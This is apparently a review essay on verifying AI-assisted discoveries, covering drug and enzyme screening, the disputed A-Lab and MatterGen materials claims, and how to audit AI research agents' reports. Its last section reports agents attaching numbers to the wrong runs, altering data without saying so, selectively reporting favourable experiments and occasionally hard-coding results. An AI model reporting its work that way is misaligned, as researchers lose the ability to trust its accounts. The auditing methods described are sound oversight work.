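A drug candidate usually has to meet several requirements, such as being potent and not toxic. If a laboratory selects compounds separately for each requirement and keeps only those on every list, the limits on the false discovery rate for the separate lists don't carry over to the final one. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal selection to control this rate for all the requirements together.

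### Results with compounds and enzymes

Conformal selection decides how many candidates to test, but it hardly changes which ones are tested. In Srivastava and Kassetty's lipophilicity experiment, 66.1% of the molecules it selected were hits, compared with 65.7% if they had taken the same number from the top of the model's ranking.

The researchers also tested the common idea of leaving out molecules whose predictions are uncertain. Selecting 124 molecules by the plain ranking gave a hit rate of 61.5%. Removing the fifth of the molecules with the most uncertain predictions before ranking lowered the rate to 59.1%. Ranking by a cautious lower estimate of lipophilicity did much worse, at 44.4%. Removing the least familiar molecules helped a little in the smallest batches, but a team looking for new kinds of drug would lose the molecules it wanted. These results come from one type of model and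 one property, so they don't rule out better uses of uncertainty, but they suggest that a laboratory should compare any such filter with the plain ranking before relying on it.

A related method did better with unfamiliar proteins. *Leveraging conformal prediction to annotate enzyme function space with limited false positives* (Ding, Luo and Luo, 2024) used it to predict which reactions enzymes speed up. With a 10% limit on false predictions, precision was about 90%. For proteins that shared less than 30% of their sequence with any protein in the training data, only 3% of predictions were false. The model had low confidence in these cases and often made no prediction, whereas the lipophilicity model scored some unfamiliar molecules too highly.

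The 3% is an average over proteins, and a protein with no prediction counts as having no errors. If the model had answered for only half of these proteins, the average error among its answers would have been 6%. The model also misses functions by not answering, and with a 20% limit it found at least one correct function for only about 40% of the least familiar proteins. Enzyme functions are classified at four levels, and the figure rose to about 60% when the researchers let the model answer at the third level if it couldn't answer at the fourth. A less specific answer can still narrow down which experiments a biologist needs to run.

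### Testing for hits or testing to learn

Choosing the most likely hits makes sense if the laboratory wants as many active compounds as possible from the next batch. It makes less sense if the laboratory wants to find out how something works, because researchers learn very little from a test whose result everyone can predict.

Suppose a result has 16 equally likely explanations, and exactly one is right. A laboratory that tests them one by one needs about eight experiments on average. If it can find experiments for which half of the remaining explanations predict one outcome and half predict the other, it needs only four, because each experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations.

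In *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to *E. coli*. They took a computer model of the bacterium's metabolism that covers 1,515 genes and deleted some of the gene functions from it. Their program had to recover the missing functions by choosing experiments, each of which tested whether bacteria lacking a certain gene would grow normally on certain nutrients. The program favoured experiments that were cheap and would divide the remaining hypotheses most evenly.

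The program spent £3.80 on nutrients to recover one function, compared with £38 when it chose experiments at random. When cost didn't restrict the choice, it needed 3 experiments instead of 25. On a harder problem, in which two enzymes carry out the same reaction and either can compensate for the loss of the other, it usually found the answer in 20 experiments, while random choice didn't find it in 64.

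A real laboratory would probably save less. Ai and colleagues took all the experimental results from the computer model, so none of them was wrong. When they compared the program's growth predictions with real experiments, 88.7% were correct. The program permanently drops any hypothesis that a result contradicts, so a single faulty measurement could eliminate the right answer. A laboratory would therefore have to repeat the experiments that eliminate the most hypotheses. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since a biologist who knew the pathway wouldn't choose experiments at random.

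Many laboratories want both hits and knowledge, and the right balance depends on how many rounds of testing remain. Suppose a laboratory can run five rounds of 100 tests, and testing the candidates most likely to be hits yields 16 hits a round, or 80 in all. If it spends the first round on informative tests and finds only 5 hits, the other four rounds have to average almost 19 hits each to catch up. That is plausible if the model is still poor and has room to improve. In the last round, the laboratory should test the candidates most likely to be hits unless someone will use the data later.

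Compounds chosen for being informative are not a random sample, so the laboratory shouldn't use them as the known inactives in conformal selection. It needs to reserve some tests for randomly chosen compounds and use the inactive ones among those instead.

### What expert judgement adds

Experts often make the final choice from a model's list, but it is hard to tell whether their judgment improves the selection. Bai, Tang and colleagues at McGill University and the drug company Merck argue in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery* that bias can make manual selection of compounds unreliable.

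In the liver fibrosis comparison described earlier, two of Co-Scientist's three choices worked and neither of Gary Peltz's two did, which seems to favour the AI system. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that Co-Scientist and Peltz chose targets, which are proteins for a drug to block, and the team then tested drugs against them in miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Peltz had chosen his targets from the literature, and drugs against one of them had already reduced scarring in two mouse models.

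The AI system's lead could easily be luck. If exactly two of the five targets work and chance decided who picked which, both will be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The AI's choices also weren't purely its own. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts selected the three top-ranked hypotheses for testing. Co-Scientist was also compared with only one scientist, and another might have chosen better targets.

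Gottweis and colleagues also looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Cancer specialists examined Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked suggestions and chose five for testing, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells. In a separate experiment, Co-Scientist proposed drugs for which it found no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts selected three of these, and one worked. The second task was harder, so the two hit rates can't be compared. Nobody reported testing the 25 suggestions that the specialists passed over in the first experiment, so we don't know whether their choice improved the hit rate.

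A laboratory can find out whether expert selection raises its hit rate by also testing some candidates that the experts would have left out. For example, it could let experts choose half of the candidates from a shortlist and draw the other half at random from the same list. If the true hit rates were 60% for the experts' choices and 33% for the random ones, it would need about 50 candidates in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories can test that many in one round, but many could over a year if they recorded who chose each candidate and why.

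There is much more evidence about what experts prefer than about whether they are right. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked researchers to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the questions in their own recent papers. Of the 6,749 participants, 5,259 gave more than 25,000 usable sets of ratings. Their willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how likely it seemed to be true as on how novel or how feasible it seemed. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Frequently cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas, even though they rated them no less novel, feasible or likely to be true.

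Nobody tested the hypotheses, so we don't know whether these preferences are mistakes. Preferring probable ideas is sensible when a failed experiment wastes months. But it also favors experiments with predictable results, from which a laboratory learns less. A laboratory that wants to learn could ask its experts which result would change their minds rather than which hypothesis they believe.

AI judges aren't ready to take over this work. Bao and colleagues asked several models to rate the same hypotheses, and the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models rated almost every hypothesis fairly well, so their scores were little help in deciding which ones to leave out. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted their preferences much better. It could help shorten a long list, but it has probably also learned the scientists' caution.

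Experts may be most useful for adding candidates that are missing from the AI's list. Bao and colleagues found that 0.8% of papers proposed that something has no effect, and every AI model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. A laboratory that takes all its hypotheses from AI may therefore compare five ways a drug could work without considering that it might have no effect.

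## Confirming that a predicted material is real and new

Laboratory tests in materials science often don't give the clear answer that the selection methods in the previous section assume. A chemist who heats the right ingredients together will always get some product, and must then work out whether it is the predicted material and whether anyone has made it before. In 2023 a team that had largely automated both judgments announced dozens of new materials, and about two years later it had to correct the announcement.

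### What "stable" means in a database

Three large public databases, the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and Alexandria, each list around 100,000 compounds that calculations predict to be stable. A program predicts stability by calculating a compound's energy and comparing it with the lowest energy the same atoms could reach by separating into other compounds. These lowest energies, plotted for every composition, form the convex hull. If the best competing mixture has an energy of −1.000 electronvolts per atom and the compound has −1.040, the compound is 40 thousandths of an electronvolt (40 meV) per atom below its competitors and counts as stable.

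A compound can wrongly look stable if the database lacks a more stable competitor. The calculation also describes matter at absolute zero, while chemists make most of these materials at high temperatures. Databases differ on which compounds are stable. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 predicted compounds that appear in more than one database and found that 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

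Most disputes about new materials come from another limitation of the calculation, which has to put a particular atom in each position even though many real crystals have no such fixed arrangement. When sodium chloride and potassium chloride crystallise together, the metal atoms sit on a regular grid, but each position holds either sodium or potassium at random. About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard collection of measured structures, contain some disorder of this kind, called compositional disorder.

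To calculate the energy of a disordered crystal, in which two elements are randomly mixed across the same positions, researchers usually assign each element to fixed positions in a repeating pattern. That pattern may exist only in the calculation, but it looks like a new compound because no measured structure matches it. A chemist who tries to make it may well get the known disordered crystal, partly because heat favours random mixing.

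### Reading a diffraction pattern

Chemists usually identify a product by powder X-ray diffraction. They grind up the sample and aim X-rays at it. The regularly spaced atoms reflect the rays strongly at certain angles, which show up as peaks on a graph. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. If two elements alternate in a regular pattern instead of mixing at random, the graph often has a few extra peaks.

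Those extra peaks can be too weak to see. X-rays scatter from electrons, so they barely distinguish iron, which has 26 electrons, from cobalt, which has 27. In two compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, the peaks that would reveal an orderly arrangement of iron and cobalt would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest peak.

Rietveld refinement is the usual way to test a proposed structure against the whole graph. A program calculates the pattern the structure would produce, then adjusts quantities such as the distances between atoms, the share of each element in a position and the amount of each compound in the sample until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A good fit shows that the structure could have produced the measured pattern. Another structure might fit equally well, so a specialist also tries the known compounds that could have formed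 from the same ingredients.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 that it attempted.

For each target, a machine-learning model proposed recipes by analogy with published ones. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. Other models identified the compounds in the sample, and an automated Rietveld refinement estimated how much of each was present. If the target made up less than half of the sample, the system tried another recipe. The system ran 353 experiments in all. People analysed an X-ray pattern themselves only when the automated fit was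 poor.

The team checked for novelty before the experiments. It chose compounds that the Materials Project labels "theoretical", meaning they aren't in the ICSD, and cross-checked their predicted stability against a similar database from Google DeepMind. It then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in data extracted from more than 24,000 publications.

### The objection that none was new

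Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after publication, according to Chemistry World (2024). He then worked through the results with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (March 2024) that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They found four kinds of error in the 36 products they classed as claimed successes, and many products had more than one.

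| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify anything | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit isn't the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The third error affected two thirds of the products. One of them was Mg₃NiO₄, in which magnesium and nickel were supposed to occupy separate positions. That arrangement would produce a peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion, and the spacing between atoms changes steadily with the ratio of the two. The spacing in the A-Lab's sample almost exactly matches that expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. Leeman and colleagues therefore identified the sample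 as one of a series of mixtures that chemists have studied for years.

When a model fits the diffraction data poorly, the sample may not contain the predicted material. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's model left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with two leftover starting materials and two known compounds.

The novelty check missed the known materials largely because the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so an ordered version of a known disordered material can be labeled "theoretical" there. Searching by formula doesn't reliably solve this, because the same compound can be written with formulas that look quite different. For example, the A-Lab's MgTi₂NiO₆ has the same elements in the same proportions as Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃, a disordered compound in the ICSD. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar cases in GNoME, which lists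 up to 2.2 million predicted crystals, though they looked at only a small fraction of it.

Their own evidence is limited because they didn't have the original measurements and had to reconstruct the patterns from published graphs. They don't claim that their fits are definitive, and they don't rule out that someone could make the ordered compounds with a different recipe.

### The reply and the correction

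Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he posted additional data in support of the results. He accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the robotics, which Leeman and colleagues also praised, but it does little to support a claim to have discovered 41 compounds, because a compound's existence doesn't depend on whether a robot or a person analysed the data.

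By January 2026, *Nature* had published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because diffraction alone couldn't distinguish the target from other known compounds. Outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis. The correction also removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which the team had mistakenly included in the system's training data.

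The published counts are confusing because the number 36 appears twice with different meanings.

| Source | Targets | Products | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 58 | 41 | Compounds the A-Lab made by itself |
| Leeman and colleagues | 58 | 43 | The same 41 and two that people helped to make; 36 "successes" and seven that made up less than half of their samples |
| Corrected paper | 57 | 36 | Compounds the A-Lab made by itself, without the one removed and the four inconclusive ones |

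At least three of the 36 "successes" that Leeman and colleagues examined are not among the 36 in the correction. They are Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds made with human help, one of which is Mg₃NiO₄. A reader who assumes the two lists match would conclude that the correction upheld every product the critics had rejected.

The old title and figures are also still in circulation. The corrected title refers to "inorganic materials", but the University of Minnesota's *Collaborative breakthrough AI research involving Assistant Professor Chris Bartel published in Nature* still gives the original title, with "novel materials". Even the copy of the corrected article on PubMed Central, a public archive, has a summary line that gives 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

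The two sides still disagree about what counts as making a predicted material. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success if it has the same basic crystal structure and overall composition, since the calculations can't represent disorder. They add that all 36 patterns require the target for a satisfactory fit. Leeman and colleagues argue that if only order distinguishes the prediction from a known compound, anyone claiming to have made the new compound has to prove that it is ordered.

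The correction settles most of the argument about novelty in the critics' favour, because it no longer claims that the materials are new to science. The looser definition of identity is reasonable for judging whether robots can carry out a synthesis, but poor for judging the database, which predicted an ordered crystal and calculated its properties for that arrangement. The A-Lab's precision depends heavily on what counts as a correct result. At least 90% of its 40 reported successes had the target's composition and basic structure, but according to Leeman and colleagues, none was a material new to science.

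The dispute was about interpreting the samples, not the robots' mixing and heating. Faster robots make interpretation a larger share of the work. The A-Lab now completes its cycle of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. If a specialist needed one day to interpret each sample, interpreting the 40 reported successes would have taken eight working weeks, while making them took 17 days.

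### A compound first reported in 1971

MatterGen, a generative AI model from Microsoft, generates crystal structures that are meant to have a chosen property. In January 2025 its developers reported that they had made one of these structures, TaCr₂O₆, in a disordered form. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026) that the sample matched a tantalum chromium oxide that chemists first reported in 1971.

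The developers had compared MatterGen's proposals with a reference collection of known structures. The old compound was in that collection, but the comparison failed to match it with the proposed one. The older description lists different coordinates for the oxygen atoms, but after a 90-degree rotation the two structures agree to within the measurement error.

The developers' refinement also gave the atoms no vibration, which is physically impossible. A crystallographer could spot this error by reading the list of fitted values. Vibration and the mix of elements in a position both affect the heights of the peaks, so a wrong value for one distorts the other. Using realistic vibration values, Juelsholt found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms. MatterGen had proposed 33%, and the known compound has 50%. The sample also contained about 10% chromium oxide impurity, whereas the developers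 had found 2%.

In the developers' defence, nobody had reported a compound with exactly the predicted proportions. Juelsholt replies that tantalum and chromium oxides form a continuous series, so anyone can produce endless "new" compounds by changing the proportions slightly. A new mixture might still be worth announcing if it had better properties. The developers had used MatterGen to look for a very hard material, but the sample was easier to compress than the known compound, with a measured stiffness of 169 gigapascals compared with 181.

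Juelsholt concludes that a person has to inspect every predicted compound to confirm that it is new, which would use up much of the time the model saves. The evidence for such a broad rule is thin. Apart from this compound and some iron oxides whose likely disorder the developers had already acknowledged, Juelsholt couldn't find any known compounds among MatterGen's published proposals. But the developers had chosen to make this compound and present it as proof that the model works, so it should have received more scrutiny than the rest. A laboratory can reasonably leave millions of proposals uninspected as long as a specialist inspects each one before anyone makes or announces it.

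### An attempt to make 34 predicted compounds

In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues reported on their attempts to make 34 compounds from the Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria databases. All had been on or close to the convex hull in at least one database when the team chose them. The team melted the elements together with an electric arc, then heated some of the samples for a week at 1,000°C, and compared ordered and disordered models of each product.

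| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted ordered structure formed | 6 |
| A different ordered structure formed, with the predicted composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure formed | 10 |
| Another disordered solid formed | 1 |
| The sample separated into several compounds, none with the predicted structure | 11 |
| The predicted structure was absent and the products remain unidentified | 4 |

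Three of the first six were new ordered compounds: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight. A fourth, YAl₃Cu₂, had a previously unreported composition, but the same elements were already known to form this type of structure in other proportions, so the team left it out of its strictest count. The remaining two, YSnCu and ScCrC₂, were already known. Of the two compounds that formed a different ordered structure, YCoSi was also already known. YCoSi₃ had been reported in a 1974 paper without a structure, which the team was the first to determine.

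By the strictest standard, 3 of the 34 attempts (9%) produced a new material. With so few attempts, the long-run rate for similar candidates could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%. Three of the ten disordered results are also uncertain, because the ordered and disordered models fit their patterns equally well.

Success rates vary too much between kinds of material for one figure to describe them all. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study in which Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, and another, of sulfides and selenides, in which none of 15 candidates formed. Gautier and colleagues worked within a single, well-understood chemical family and chose compounds that were predicted to be stable by a wide margin.

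Simple filters would have prevented many of the failed attempts. Di Gianluca and colleagues used an existing model that estimates, from the formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. They also calculated whether each predicted structure would hold together when its atoms vibrate. Eleven of the 34 candidates had a disorder probability below 20%, were stable according to OQMD and passed the vibration test. Eight of these formed an ordered compound with the predicted composition, while none of the other 23 did. By the strictest standard, 27% of the 11 were new materials, compared with 9% of all 34. But the team chose these criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria will probably work less well on the next set of candidates.

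### What to check before announcing a material

These cases suggest four checks that a specialist should complete before anyone changes a database entry from "predicted" to "made".

The literature search should come first, because it takes a few hours and can make the experiment unnecessary. It has to cover papers as well as the structure database. Di Gianluca and colleagues found the papers on YSnCu, ScCrC₂ and YCoSi only after making the compounds. YSnCu was even in the ICSD, but the Materials Project still labelled it "theoretical". The ICSD lacked the disordered form of MgCuP₂O₇, one of the A-Lab's products, although chemists had reported it in the 1990s. The search should include every known compound of the same elements, in any proportions, because a search for the exact formula TaCr₂O₆ would not have found the 1971 compound.

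A program can help by comparing the positions of the atoms and ignoring which elements they are. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, used such a program on an ordinary desktop computer to compare GdNiSn₄, a compound they had made, with entries in the ICSD and the Materials Project. The closest matches had a different symmetry label, while two compounds with the same label had very different structures. A comparison like this might well have flagged MatterGen's compound, since it doesn't depend on how someone wrote down the coordinates.

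The second check is to measure the composition of individual grains, using an electron microscope with an X-ray detector. The average composition of the whole sample reveals little, because it roughly matches what the chemist put in, whatever compounds formed. The A-Lab reported making K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, but Leeman and colleagues could explain the diffraction pattern as a known phosphate without chromium, mixed with chromium oxide. Measuring single grains would show whether the phosphate contains chromium. The same measurement on MatterGen's compound would have tested the developers' figure for tantalum without relying on the refinement.

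Next, a specialist should fit ordered and disordered models to the same data, along with known compounds and leftover starting materials. This check addresses the most common error in the A-Lab results, which involved 24 products with no evidence of order. It would also have exposed the eight cases in which the fitted structure wasn't the predicted one. If a simpler, known structure fits as well as the new one, the specialist shouldn't claim the new one. The fitted values should also be checked for anything physically impossible, such as MatterGen's motionless atoms. An older published structure of LuNiSn₄, a relative of Zhang and colleagues' compound, had tin atoms impossibly close together. The mistake spread into the Materials Project, which lists several related compounds with the same wrong structure.

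The last check is an independent second measurement, which matters most when X-rays on a powder can't distinguish between the rival models. Another powder scan on the same instrument would have the same limitation. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, and they easily distinguish iron from cobalt or chromium. Neutron diffraction could therefore resolve the uncertainty about the iron and cobalt compounds among the 34, and could have shown whether the iron and chromium in the A-Lab's Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ were ordered. A laboratory could also grow and measure a single crystal, which is how Zhang and colleagues found the mistake in LuNiSn₄. Growing a suitable crystal can be slow, so a laboratory might reserve this for materials it intends to announce or that many others will reuse.

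Measuring the predicted property in a sample doesn't confirm that the sample is the predicted material. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (Prakash, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of 18 AI-generated candidates made in the lab were superconducting above 4.2 kelvin. X-ray measurements showed that the predicted structures had generally not formed, so this result doesn't mean that half the predictions were correct. Most of the samples were disordered alloys or mixtures containing known compounds. One candidate, Nb₂TaZr, became superconducting at 9.7 kelvin, about half the predicted temperature and within the range already known for simple niobium–zirconium alloys.

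Much of this checking can still be automated. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a program that compared each pattern with known compounds, predicted compounds and a disordered version of every ordered structure, so disorder was a possible result from the start. They also identified the compounds by hand. The AI model Claude ran refinements and searched the literature under their direction, but the researchers compared its output with the measurements and made the final choice of structure for every sample.

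## Checking a research report written by an AI agent

A specialist can examine a predicted material, which is a single claim, in a few days, but an AI agent's research report can make a hundred claims based on more work than anyone has time to repeat. Kosmos, an agent from the company Edison Scientific, starts from a dataset and a research objective. It runs for up to 12 hours, analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses, and then writes three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the agent performs 166 data analyses and reads 1,500 papers in an average run. They assume an expert needs two hours for each analysis and 15 minutes for each paper. At that rate, repeating a single run would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work.

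Someone with only a few days can check such a report in five steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims, and mark the ones that the main conclusion depends on.
2. Sort the claims by whether they come from the data, from the literature or from the agent's own interpretation.
3. Trace each number to the run that produced it.
4. Redo the analyses that carry the conclusion, starting from the original data.
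5. Compare the main finding with a simple null model, which shows what chance alone would produce.

### Splitting and sorting the claims

One sentence in a report can contain several claims that need different checks. In one run, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice to explain why cooling protects the brain from injury. It found that the cooled brains had less of the raw ingredients of nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) but more finished nucleotides. It also found papers describing how cold or oxygen-starved cells save energy by recycling nucleotides. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides rather than making more from scratch.

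The data claim held up well. The scientists who collected the measurements had analysed them separately, and the two analyses gave almost identical changes for the 15 substances that Kosmos ranked highest. The conclusion is weaker because the measurements show how much of each substance was present at one moment, and distinguishing recycling from new production requires following the substances over time. Someone who checked only the numbers would have missed this problem. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the conclusion about new production isn't definitive.

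Conclusions that combine data with literature, like this one, are called synthesis claims. To check one, an expert has to ask whether the evidence could also fit a different explanation, even if every number and citation is right.

### How often Kosmos was right

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge whether each of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports was supported or refuted. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search and compared the result with the statement, without seeing the agent's code or the papers it cited. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

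| Type of statement | Judged | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Hiding the code made the test more independent, because a scientist who follows an agent's code can easily repeat its mistakes. But when the scientist's result differed from the agent's, the scientist may have been wrong, or both may have used reasonable methods that give different results. The true accuracy could therefore be somewhat higher than 79.4%.

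The sample has only 19 synthesis statements, so the agent's long-run accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The gap in accuracy between synthesis and data analysis is probably real, but the gap between data analysis and literature could easily be due to chance. Many of the paper's authors work for Edison Scientific, and the team itself chose the three reports as representative examples. A laboratory that uses a different agent, or a newer version of this one, should keep its own record of errors by type and use it to replace these figures as soon as it can.

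### Where to spend ten checks

Suppose a report makes 20 data claims, 10 literature claims and 10 synthesis claims. At the Kosmos error rates, about nine of the 40 claims would be wrong, made up of about 2.9 data claims, 1.8 literature claims and 4.2 synthesis claims. An expert who checked only the ten synthesis claims would find about four errors, compared with about two from checking ten claims chosen at random.

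This assumes that a check always finds the error if there is one. That is least likely for synthesis, where the error may be that nobody thought of another explanation. If the expert catches only half of the synthesis errors but all of the others, ten checks on synthesis find 2.1 errors, only slightly more than the 1.7 found by ten random checks.

Checks also take different amounts of time. Based on estimates in the Kosmos paper, an expert can check a literature claim in 15 minutes by reading one paper, and a data claim in two hours. Suppose a synthesis claim takes four hours. An expert with 20 hours could check five synthesis claims and find about 2.1 errors. If the expert first spent two and a half hours checking all ten literature claims, there would still be time for four synthesis claims, and the expert would find about 3.5 errors in total. It therefore makes sense to do the quick checks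 first, even though literature claims are wrong less than half as often as synthesis claims.

The number of errors found is not the best measure of a check if most of them don't affect the decision. Suppose the main conclusion is a synthesis claim that depends on three data claims and one literature claim. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.855³ × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 30%. The expert should check these five claims first, then divide the remaining time among the other claims by type.

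### Tracing numbers to the right run

Many wrong numbers in agents' reports are real results put in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 research problems in the computational and physical sciences. The benchmark's organisers released all the files the agents produced, so the team could look for the source of each number.

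People labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers. They traced 158 to the right result and classed 45 as settings or extraction errors. The other 53 were unsupported. Of those, 47 were in the agent's files but described a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source in the files. After correcting for the team's deliberate oversampling of some kinds of claim, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files. The six missing numbers aren't proof of fabrication, since an agent may have calculated a value and not saved it.

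In one paper, the agent reported an accuracy of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the accuracy of the baseline that method was meant to beat. In another, it reported a standard deviation as an average error. In a third, it reported a computing overhead of 1.57, but the files contained that number only as the time in seconds that a step had taken.

The obvious automatic check, searching the files for each number, would accept all three of these. In the study, this search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It would be little better at catching invented numbers, because an agent's files can contain thousands of values, many of which round to the same few digits. When the team slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered values also matched a value in the files.

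Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on each matching value in the files. The score for a match is

shared words / √(all distinct words × words around the number).

If the passage supplies nine words and the label has four, with three shared, there are ten distinct words and the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or 0.32. A number needs a score of at least 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with ten nearby wrong values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583. If any wrong value scores as high as the reported number, the checker doesn't certify the reported number, because the match could be a coincidence.

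Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers, and more than half of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable too. Somebody still has to look up each uncertified number, but a laboratory would usually be wrong to treat it as an error.

The team also gave the labelling task to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that belonged elsewhere. The model and the checker work better together. In a test on numbers that the team hadn't used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable. A laboratory could skip the numbers that both accept and have a person trace the rest, starting with those that support the main conclusion. The person would probably still have to trace more than three-quarters of the numbers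 in an ordinary report, since the checker alone accepts only 23%.

A person tracing a number should open the result file and check that the entry is for the right method, dataset and measure, and that an average covers all the runs the paper mentions. This is much quicker if the laboratory requires the agent to name the file and entry for every number it reports. Someone still has to open the entry, because an agent that copies the wrong number can also cite the wrong source.

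Checking only the headline numbers may make the others seem more reliable than they are. An AI judge, which tested only two or three points about numbers in each paper, rated papers by the agent Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly for integrity as those by one of the two best agents. But the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% for the other agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly and is less careful with the rest, though they would need more human labels to confirm this.

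### What logs and code reveal

Some errors can't be found by reading the finished paper alone. In the same benchmark, the AI judge checked the papers against the agents' code, and the papers failed 52% of these checks. One paper described 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeats when the agent had run nine. The judge found hard-coded results in only about 1% of the relevant checks.

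Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much it helps to check an agent's logs and code as well as its paper. They tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an artificial task that neither could have seen in training. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of performance and reporting only the experiments that turned out well. An AI auditor judged whether each fault was present. It was right 51% of the time with only the paper, close to what guessing would achieve if half the cases were faulty, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

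Even with all the material available, the auditor was wrong about a quarter of the time. The auditor was an AI model, so a human expert might gain more or less from the same material.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that either agent trained on the test data or deliberately chose measures that made its results look better. But both agents sometimes created their own data, or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning this in their papers. Both also tended to report experiments that scored well on the test set, even if the training or validation results were weak.

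Selective reporting is especially hard to find by reading a report or rerunning its analysis, because the reported analysis gives the same result every time and the error lies in leaving out the other results. Suppose an agent runs 166 analyses, the average for Kosmos, and each tests for an effect that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight will look significant. A paper that presents the best of these can be accurate in every detail and still be wrong about the effect. A checker can see from the agent's logs that it made 166 attempts.

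Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. After Owen removed the effects of improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Before anyone reads the report, a laboratory should therefore ask for the code, the complete logs, the raw result files and a list of every analysis the agent tried. Ding and colleagues found that many systems don't release all of this. Without the logs, an expert can't know how many analyses the agent tried, so the main finding needs a test on new data.

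An AI judge's overall verdict can't replace these records. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge grade 30 of the benchmark's papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. Each judge was consistent with itself, so repeating either one's assessment wouldn't have revealed the disagreement.

### Redoing the main analysis and comparing it with chance

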